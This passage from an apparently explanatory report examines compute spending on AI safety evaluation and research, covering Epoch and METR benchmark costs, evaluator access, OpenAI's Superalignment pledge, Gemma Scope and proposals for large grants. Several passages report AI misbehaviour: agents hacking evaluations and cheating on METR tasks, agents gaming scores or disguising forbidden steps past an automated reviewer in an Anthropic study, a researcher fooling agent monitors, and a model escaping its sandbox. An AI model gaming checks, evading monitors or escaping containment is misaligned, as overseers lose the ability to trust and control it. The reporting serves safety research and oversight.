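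The limit did not hold because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch metered it at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. If all 65 failed attempts reached it, the run cost about $37,000. Epoch corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405. The correction is imperfect because the model could see a budget meter that overstated how much money it had left, and it may have paced its work accordingly.

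Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000. By Epoch's accounting, the first $20,000 bought two solutions and the next $200,000 bought three more, at about $67,000 each. Spending eleven times as much therefore produced two and a half times as many solutions, or about 30% more for each doubling of spending if the returns followed a smooth curve.

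This is a rough estimate from very few successes, and Epoch did not design the extra attempts to measure returns. The model solved one problem on all six attempts, so the repeats added nothing to the count of solved problems. The successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total. Nobody could have known beforehand which problems were worth the money, and about 98% of it went on failures, including 172 completed attempts at 56 problems that the model never solved.

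All the successes on the three extra problems cost more than $300, so a larger budget per attempt helped. Luck also mattered, because the model solved two of those problems in only one of three attempts each. If a model solves a problem a third of the time, it fails a single attempt 67% of the time and five attempts in a row 13% of the time.

FrontierMath Erdős tests a model's capability in hard mathematics, and a better score doesn't make any model safer. But tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, often have the same form, with many attempts and an automatic check. A finding that a model cannot do something then holds only for the budget the evaluator spent. An evaluator who stopped at $300 would have missed the solution that GPT-6 Astra found for $617, while a criminal or a hostile state might spend far more. Extra compute makes negative findings more trustworthy,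 though at the Erdős rates each further discovery costs several times as much as the early ones.

Even $220,000 worth of failed attempts was a poor guide to what was possible. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch's attempts had left 12 of those 17 open. Epoch could have looked for such solutions by spending more on the same model or by waiting a few weeks.

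Compute also created work for people, such as the informal explanations Bloom wrote of the five solutions. He and Adamczewski regard these explanations as placeholders until experts write full papers.

### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. To find the horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and it has measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder.

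In its *Progress Report* for December 2025 to February 2026, METR called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". It later estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it had not withdrawn the warning by August.

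More runs would barely help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that a newer model does the same on 16-hour tasks, with an even chance on each of the mixed ones. The standard error of its average success rate is then

SE = √(B/T + W/(T × n))

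where T is the number of tasks and n the number of runs per task. B is the variance in success rates between tasks, here 1/6, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task, here 1/12.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 19 percentage points |
| 5 | 60 | 300 | 18 percentage points |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | 9.5 percentage points |

Using ten times the compute on the same five tasks reduces the error by less than one point. Adding fifteen tasks instead halves the error and requires fewer than half as many runs.

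Timing people on long tasks is expensive. With three contractors at $150 an hour, as in the invented budget, timing a 16-hour task costs $7,200 and timing a 200-hour task costs $90,000. In January 2026, before correcting an error in its model that March, METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, or growing about sevenfold a year. If tasks had to lengthen at the same rate, the cost of timing each one would also rise about sevenfold a year. Expert estimates are cheaper, but they make the scale less certain at the task lengths that the best models can handle.

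Evaluators can save labour by choosing tasks that already exist. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR and Epoch built, an AI agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. The original program supplies the task, and evaluators can presumably check a copy by comparing its behaviour with the original's. Agents can already complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026.

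But METR also found that agents do best on tasks where progress is easy to verify and much worse on tasks that require strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary. An evaluator who spent a large compute budget only on easily verified tasks would probably overestimate what agents can do in general.

Cheating adds to the reviewers' work, because people have to check each additional run of a model that cheats. In some apparently successful runs on METR's long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. In June 2026, METR could not produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert attributes to the model's cheating.

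### What the funders pay for

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave Epoch $600,000 in July 2026 under the label "Compute budget", according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That would cover 29 Erdős runs at the intended limit, or fewer than three efforts the size of all the Erdős attempts combined. In October 2026 it gave Epoch $22.7 million in general support, 38 times as much. Epoch can also spend general support on compute, so its full compute budget can't be inferred from the labelled grant.

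Epoch has different costs for a separate set of unsolved mathematics problems, whose answers Lean cannot check. It commissions a program to check the answers to each problem. Its main cost for this set is paying mathematicians, because the problems and programs take so much labour, according to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*. Epoch sells access to the programs to help pay for new problems, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

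METR's compute budget has reportedly grown very fast, but AI companies meet part of its need by providing "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. METR accepts no funding from them. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limited recruiting to some degree, especially given how much AI companies pay. By June 2026, METR was crediting donors' support for a round of hiring. METR therefore seems to spend extra money on staff first.

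Barnes also cites free model access as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. A company that supplies an evaluator's tokens could stop supplying them after an unwelcome result. A compute grant that let METR pay for its own queries would weaken that threat, even if it led to no extra tests.

### Access that money cannot buy

| Kind of access | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Paid queries | Anyone who pays | Testing released models for as long as the company sells them |
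| Open weights | Anyone with enough chips | Repeating tests, altering the model and studying its internal activity |
| Pre-release and internal models | Groups that the company chooses | Finding dangers before release or during internal use |
| Internal records and systems | Groups that the company chooses | Checking how the company trains, monitors and uses its models |
| Weights of closed models | Groups that the company chooses | Studying the internals of the most capable systems |

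Paid access can end without warning. When METR updated its time horizons in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Open models avoid this problem. METR's *Featured Research* lists its 2025 evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. To test an open model, METR must still find a supplier that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

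METR negotiates with developers for access to closed models. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, and METR takes no pay for its risk assessments. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also saw non-public information, such as how the companies use their models internally.

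One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. No outside group could have run this test by buying queries. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read much of a model's reasoning.

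The UK AI Security Institute, which METR names as a partner, also relies on voluntary agreements, because no British law requires companies to share unreleased models. With a larger budget, the institute could test more thoroughly, but it still could not test a model that a company refused to share.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require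 narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier make narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish subject to redactions. The highest tier is the employee-like access that METR has. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is starting in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic chooses who gets access, which makes experts worry about the evaluators' independence.

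OpenAI was further behind in October. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

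Embedded evaluation needs very little outside capital, because the company supplies the machines. At the $250,000 a year per evaluator assumed earlier, a team of six costs $1.5 million a year, nearly all of it salaries. The evaluators are also hard to share between projects. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. If METR also placed separate teams of six at Google, Meta and OpenAI, it would need 24 people able to judge a frontier company's safety work, and the companies are trying to hire the same people.

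## Compute for safety teams inside AI companies

A large AI company has far more compute than any grant could buy. Its managers divide the chips among training new models, serving customers and research, and allot each safety team a share. Unlike a group with a cash grant, a safety team cannot choose between chips and another researcher.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute so that it could do the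 work of extra researchers.

Less than a year later, just after Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from the ordinary company budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Researchers can ask for more between budgets, but leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute prevented more ambitious projects.

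Kahn's sources were anonymous, and most research teams want more chips than they get, but Leike also complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Five of his sources said the shortage was worst in the months after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped working at the company. Another thought the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute depended heavily on Sutskever's standing, but if the shortage existed from the start, even a cofounder's support had not been enough.

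### How much the pledge was worth

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% in the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. It was also unclear what the 20% was a share of, because "secured" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The table applies three readings of the pledge to the 2023 figure, assuming a team of 25 and the same $2.50 an hour as earlier.

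| Share of the 2023 chips in a given year | Chips | Chips per team member | Yearly value per team member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,600 | 824 | $18 million |
| 5% | 5,150 | 206 | $4.5 million |
| 1% | 1,030 | 41 | $0.9 million |

Even the figure in the bottom row is five times the compute that an Anthropic fellow gets, and more than the $750,000 per researcher in the hypothetical compute grant. Superalignment could therefore have had more compute per person than almost any group outside the companies and still not had enough for its own plans. A team that wants to train automated researchers near the scale of the company's best models can use up 41 chips very quickly.

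The pledge became easier to keep as OpenAI grew. The 20,600 chips in the top row are only 1.2% of the company's 2025 compute. On that generous reading, the pledge would total about 82,000 chip-years, which OpenAI could provide in one year with less than 5% of the chips it had in 2025. The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027.

OpenAI denies breaking its promise. It told US senators in 2024 that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that it was still keeping it. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI called the new team its main bet but expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, and described the team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting that product work towards the 20% would be a loose reading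 of the promise. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept the commitment only if they knew how much compute each team received.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the question in a New Yorker article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?". According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, they reported after an 18-month investigation that Superalignment had received only 1–2% of compute. Kahn's account also mentions "1% or 2%", but only as an example of a schedule that the pledge's wording might allow, so the reported figure does not confirm that account. On such a schedule, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in its first year and still kept the letter of the pledge.

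### Which companies publish a safety share

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic made compute allocation one of three measures it shares with the public, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12%.

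Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it classed compute that served safety and capability equally as capability work. The opposite rule would have given a higher safety share for the same week, though nobody outside the company knows by how much. One week is also a small sample, since a large training run could account for most of the compute used. Anthropic also cautions that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company plans to publish the measures regularly and to let its embedded outside evaluators monitor them.

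No other leading developer appears to publish a comparable share. OpenAI has given another 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. That figure, discussed in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), is the extra compute used to monitor OpenAI's models and doesn't include research.

Outsiders have tried to estimate safety effort from what companies publish. *How much of AI labs research is safety* used a language model to judge, from titles, whether each of a company's research outputs was about safety. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google DeepMind's titles came from a paper index, which includes work that would never reach a company's front page. The method also gives a short essay the same weight as a project that used thousands of chips.

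Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Applying Anthropic's 6% to that gives about $360 million, or $710 million a year. The true sum could be far from this, because the sampled week fell just after those six months and the two sources may define research differently. If the estimate is roughly right and Anthropic had 500 people working on safety, each would have about $1.4 million of compute a year, eight times the rate for a fellow.

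### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has used company compute to make research tools and given them away. In 2024 Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released *Gemma Scope*, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

When a language model reads a token, it represents the token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. In the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the list has 3,584 numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to split the list into separate, more readable features. It has two steps:

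f = J(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the list of activations, and E, b, D and c are parameters that the autoencoder learns. The function J sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The result, f, is a much longer list, with 16,384 entries or more, nearly all of them zero. The second step tries to rebuild the original activations from the few entries that remain. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

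The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features, which are usually easier to interpret, but loses more of the original information. A researcher then looks at the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what the feature represents.

Training one autoencoder takes little compute, but it covers only one place in one model. The 9-billion-parameter model has 42 layers and the 2-billion-parameter model has 26, with three places of interest in each layer, for a total of 204 places. Training a smaller and a larger autoencoder at each place makes 408, before counting variants with different values of λ. The larger autoencoders for the 9-billion-parameter model have up to about 940 million parameters each.

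The activations also take a lot of storage. Recording 8 billion tokens at four bytes per number takes about 115 terabytes for one place in the bigger model and 14,000 for all 126 places. Saving the activations lets the team train several autoencoders on the same data without running the language model each time. Lieberum and nine colleagues reported storing about 20 pebibytes, or 22,500 terabytes, and used a little over 20% of the compute that OpenAI had needed to train GPT-3 in 2020.

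The computing for this project would have cost roughly $146,000. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². An H100 that completes 3 × 10¹⁴ a second, about a third of its theoretical maximum, would need 58,000 hours at $2.50 an hour. Storing all the data in the cloud would cost $450,000 a month, assuming a monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Ten researchers at $250,000 a year would cost $1.25 million for six months. A well-funded outside group could have paid for all this, although failed runs would add to the cost. It would have had more trouble finding ten people who could do the work and building storage fast enough to keep the chips busy.

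In December 2025 Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, a much bigger successor that covers every size of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. At the same assumed price, storing the data alone would cost $2.2 million a month. The collection includes transcoders, which imitate a step of the model's calculation instead of rebuilding a single list of activations, so researchers can use them to trace how one feature leads to another.

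### Whether the released tools were useful

Anyone can download both collections instead of paying to train their own, and one machine is enough for many experiments with them. A researcher can see which features are active as the model reads a question, then strengthen or remove one and check whether the answer changes. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, including two members of the DeepMind team, used Gemma Scope to look for features that track whether the model recognises a name. Strengthening these features could make a chat model refuse questions about well-known people, or invent facts about people who did not exist. The open-source attribution graph tools released by Anthropic's fellows also work with Gemma Scope's transcoders.

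Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods were less encouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with classifiers built directly on activations across 113 datasets, and found no consistent advantage for the features. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested ways to steer Gemma 2 towards chosen concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and autoencoders also did worse than simpler ways of altering activations.

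DeepMind's own team reached a similar view in March 2025, in a post titled *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. In its tests, a simple linear classifier on the activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than the autoencoder features did. The team gave this line of research a lower priority but still expected autoencoders to help researchers explore a model when they do not know what to look for. That may be why it later released a second collection.

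The negative results are also a benefit of the compute. University groups could test the method on a large model because DeepMind had already paid to train the autoencoders, and their findings probably saved others from building on it. But the autoencoders work only on the models DeepMind made them for, so researchers who want to study a newer model depend on the company to release a new set.

### Research compute beside salaries

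Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last row gives research compute as a share of research compute and staff costs together.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Staff | at most 2,900 | 48 | 72 |
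| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Research compute share | at least 59% | 75% | 72% |

The Chinese figures come from the two companies' share-listing documents. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its own projections, and its staff figure includes all costs other than compute. The staff rows cover salespeople and office staff as well as researchers, so the capital share of research alone must be higher than the table shows. But research compute also includes the final training of models for sale, so a researcher at these companies controls far less than the average amount.

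Anthropic's spending has since grown. Its revenue was $6.6 million per employee over the past 12 months and $33 billion in total over the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These figures imply somewhat more than 5,000 employees. Dividing the Tom's Hardware estimate by that headcount gives over $2 million a year of compute for training, research and internal use per employee, including those who do no research.

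### What a donor can influence

A donor cannot add much to an AI company's compute budget. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, about $49 million a day, so $100 million would pay for about two days. A company could also accept a grant for safety compute and quietly cut its own safety allocation by the same amount.

Compute is in shorter supply than money. Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it has, according to Tom's Hardware. It earned $16.3 billion from customers in those six months and spent $2.4 billion serving them, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. Managers who move chips from customers to a safety team may therefore give up revenue worth several times what the chips cost, which helps explain why they refuse safety teams' requests for compute.

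Incidents can change the allocation faster than pledges do. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

Campaigners want AI companies to commit compute to safety before the next accident. In a forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies give safety a quarter of their compute once models score 205 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The comparison is loose because nuclear regulators require particular safeguards, and the spending results from those requirements.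 A company that had to reach a percentage could relabel existing work as safety.

Shareholders will have little power to impose such a target on Anthropic. Its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the company lists its shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose trustees have no financial stake can generally elect most of the directors, so a campaign would have to persuade a few trustees and founders.

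Governments that buy AI services are better placed to write terms into a contract. The dispute over Superalignment shows that the terms would need to measure a company's commitment against the chip-hours actually available each quarter, set a quarterly minimum so that the company could not leave most of the compute to the final year, and define which work counts. Someone independent would also need to see the allocation records. A donor can pay for this independent review, because six embedded evaluators would cost about 0.2% as much as the $710 million of safety compute estimated for Anthropic.

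## Proposals for hundred-million-dollar compute grants

The Center for AI Safety's cluster, which has served hundreds of researchers, is worth at most about $9 million a year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks donors should be willing to give a single group more than ten times as much for compute. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, he argues that very capable AI may arrive soon, so funders should aim to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on safety over the next two or three years. He supports higher salaries and faster growth for existing groups, but thinks these can't use enough money in time. He thinks the obvious way to spend faster is to pay for AI systems that do safety work themselves.

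### Hobbhahn's three stages

A group would first sketch a pipeline, meaning an automated process that AI agents can run with little human help. Hobbhahn's most obvious example is monitoring. One set of agents tries to sneak harmful actions past a monitor, the software that watches AI agents for misbehaviour, while another set improves the monitor to catch them. Every round uses compute and produces a score. If the pipeline keeps improving as spending rises, the funder increases the grant. Hobbhahn gives these example budgets:

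| Grant | Compute | Staff and other costs | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | 60% |
| $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | 71% |
| $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | 93% |

Compute rises 33-fold from the top row to the bottom, while other costs rise fourfold. If the other costs were all for staff at $250,000 each, the group would grow from 8 people to 32, and compute per person would rise from $375,000 to $3.1 million. That is more than twice the rough estimate of $1.4 million for a safety researcher at Anthropic. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million would rent about 4,600 chips for a year. Hobbhahn sets a length of one year for the smallest grant but none for the others, and says the largest could follow the middle one within a few months.

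He wants funders to announce the programme publicly, because applicants now assume that nobody would consider a request of this size. The people best suited to run such a project often have other good options, such as starting a company, and he doubts they would turn those down without a firm commitment. Universities, nonprofits and companies could all apply if they published enough detail for others to copy the work. Apollo, which is building a monitoring product, could be a candidate.

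To qualify for the next grant, a group would plot a proxy for safety against money spent on the pipeline. The funder and the group would agree beforehand on what the plot has to show. Before the $108 million grant, for example, they might require four more points with little or no sign of diminishing returns.

Four points are weak evidence for such a large increase in scale. Suppose each point is a separate run costing twice as much as the one before, and the four runs together use the $10 million of compute. The largest run then costs $5.3 million, and the funder has to guess the results at almost 19 times that scale.

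Requiring little or no diminishing returns is also stricter than a funder needs. In Epoch's attempts on the Erdős problems, each doubling of spending produced roughly 30% more solutions. A safety pipeline with the same returns would produce 2.4 times as many results from $100 million as from $10 million, and each extra result would cost over six times as much as an early one. The extra results might still be worth funding if the early ones had cost far less than they were worth. A limit on the cost of the next result would therefore serve a funder better than a rule about how fast returns diminish.

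### AI systems as researchers

Like most of the largest figures for compute, Hobbhahn's assume that the money will run AI systems as researchers. The best evidence that this can work comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on small open models, fixing one fault at a time, such as deception or a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The agents proposed training methods, tried each with about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and kept improving their scores on public benchmarks for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for methods, which covered seven of the faults. On all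 seven, the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the fixes survive extensive further training, and they studied only faults that people already know how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that automated research without such measures could contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, so that developers wrongly believe they have made a system safe.

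### When the proxy stops measuring safety

The most common objection to Hobbhahn's plan is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people or machines aim for it. One of his example safety measures is the number of distinct, seriously misaligned features that a pipeline finds in a model and an expert confirms. A pipeline that aims for a high count could split one feature into dozens of near copies. A commenter on his post raised the deeper problem that even a well-behaved model presumably needs a feature for deception to recognise deception. The expert is supposed to reject such findings, but this takes more time as the pipeline produces more features.

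Hobbhahn concedes that this might happen. He would look for more robust measures, and if none held up against the pipelines, he would count that as useful negative evidence and stop the programme. This answer is persuasive for a $5 million grant, because failure at that stage costs little. It is weaker for a $108 million grant, because a measure that held up at a small scale might fail only after the group has spent most of the money. The answer also assumes that somebody would notice the failure.

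Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 attempts by their agents and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Others wrote training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden step so that the automated reviewer would approve it. Only one of the 39 came near the top of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. But Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring itself.

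The study's other protection was the hidden benchmark. A funder could similarly commission a test that the grantee never sees and base the next grant on the result. The funder would need researchers to write a new test for each stage, because a group learns something about a test whenever it receives a score.

The shortage of good tests also limits how much money this kind of work can use. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, so the ten searches cost up to $9,600. Half an hour on one chip for each of the 1,601 methods adds about 800 GPU-hours, which cost about $2,000. Leaving out the cost of scoring, $100 million would pay for more than 8,000 studies like this one, but nobody has thousands of well-understood faults with reliable tests. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before approving each benchmark.

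Harder faults would cost more to study because some may appear only when an agent works for days. If each attempt used eight chips for three days, the same 1,601 attempts would cost $2.3 million, and $100 million would still cover 43 such studies. A group could spend $100 million this way, but it would first need dozens of hard problems with tests that people trust.

The commenter who asked about misaligned features also set a higher standard for the measure. Because $100 million is a sizeable part of all the money available for reducing extreme risks from AI, they said, a good score should mean that the group has removed a sizeable part of the risk. A reply in the same discussion held that funders are not short of money and could pay for such grants without taking anything from existing groups. This is only partly true of the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. It says in *We’re Urgently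 Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, so a $108 million grant would be about a tenth of the year's total. It also expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

### Compute for ordinary experiments

In *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, published in late 2025, the pseudonymous writer GradientDissenter made a more modest estimate that compute for safety research could absorb very roughly $100 million a year. A separate entry covers compute for AI agents that do research. GradientDissenter wrote that this didn't work yet but might one day absorb almost unlimited money. All the entries are suggestions for spending once better opportunities have run out.

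$100 million would give each of an assumed 500 empirical researchers outside the companies $200,000, slightly more than the $192,000 a year at which MATS caps compute for its technical fellows. Hobbhahn's largest proposed grant would give the same sum to one group.

GradientDissenter bases the estimate on the observation that safety researchers outside the companies mostly don't feel short of compute from day to day, while those inside say they gain a great deal from having plenty of it. GradientDissenter's preferred explanation is that outside researchers haven't imagined what they could do with more. As some support for this, OpenAI's Superalignment team kept asking for more compute even though it probably already had far more per person than outside groups. People seem to plan larger projects when they have more compute. But company researchers don't pay for chips out of a budget that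 could also hire a colleague, so an outside group might not choose to pay for some of the experiments that seem valuable inside a company.

GradientDissenter also suggests that outside groups lack infrastructure and supplier contracts, and that experiments on many chips are fiddly and slow to run. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope fits this explanation well, because an outside group could have afforded the chips but would have struggled to find staff and build storage. If infrastructure is the obstacle, a funder should pay for engineers as well as chips.

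Two other explanations are at least as plausible. One is that researchers whose ideas need thousands of chips tend to take jobs at companies that have them, so those who stay outside are the ones whose projects fit a small budget. More compute would then change little unless it persuaded some company researchers to leave, which would also take competitive salaries. The other is that outside researchers may lack access to the models they need. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours its alignment score reached 65%, against 72% for the released model. Anthropic does not sell unfinished models, so no outside group could have done this with any amount of compute, and the same chips are more useful to researchers inside the company.

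A funder could distinguish between some of these explanations by giving a few outside groups an engineer and ten times their usual compute. If the groups soon found good uses for the compute, a lack of infrastructure or imagination had been holding them back. If not, the cause would more likely be limited model access or the kind of researcher who stays outside.

### Buying chips instead of giving cash

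Tyler John's *Just Compute* proposes a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy leading chips and share them among academics and nonprofits doing research for the public good, including AI safety. This would be a much larger version of the Center for AI Safety's cluster. John also argues that buying the chips would slow the companies building the most advanced AI, because they could not use any chips the nonprofit holds.

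That effect would be small. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $1 billion rents about 46,000 chips for a year, less than 3% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025.

A commenter asked why one organisation should both run a data centre and judge research proposals, and why researchers should prefer its chips to money they could spend on any cloud or on something else. One reply was that chip time may be underpriced. If AI systems become able to do valuable research, an hour on a chip will be worth far more, and a nonprofit that owns chips will gain, unlike one that holds credits in dollars. The recent rise in rental prices shows that the risk of higher prices is real, but a long rental contract protects against it without the nonprofit having to run a data centre.

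John conceded that operating a data centre probably doesn't make sense because of the overhead. He had wanted one to guarantee access to chips, and to draw them away from the leading companies rather than from other cloud customers. He was less concerned that researchers might prefer to spend the money on something else, because a single-purpose fund is simpler to run and easier to explain to donors. But a funder that pays only for compute doesn't learn whether a group would choose chips or people if given cash.

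### Scrutiny of compute budgets

Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with each dollar, worry that compute spending gets less scrutiny than their other giving. A group normally considers whether it needs a post before hiring someone, but a researcher with a compute budget may run a $50,000 experiment without anyone asking how the result could reduce risk. The usual answer is that salaries cost far more than experiments, so compute is the wrong place to look for waste. A $10,000 experiment costs about as much as two weeks of work by a researcher paid $250,000 a year.

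The answer holds for most current projects but not for Hobbhahn's largest grant, where compute costs 12.5 times as much as everything else. The plot of spending against results is meant to provide the missing check, but it covers the whole pipeline, not each experiment. One sceptic in the same debate would give very little extra money for experiments of any size, because the companies already run many and, in the sceptic's view, experiments don't address the hardest parts of making AI safe.

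### Whether grantmakers are the limit

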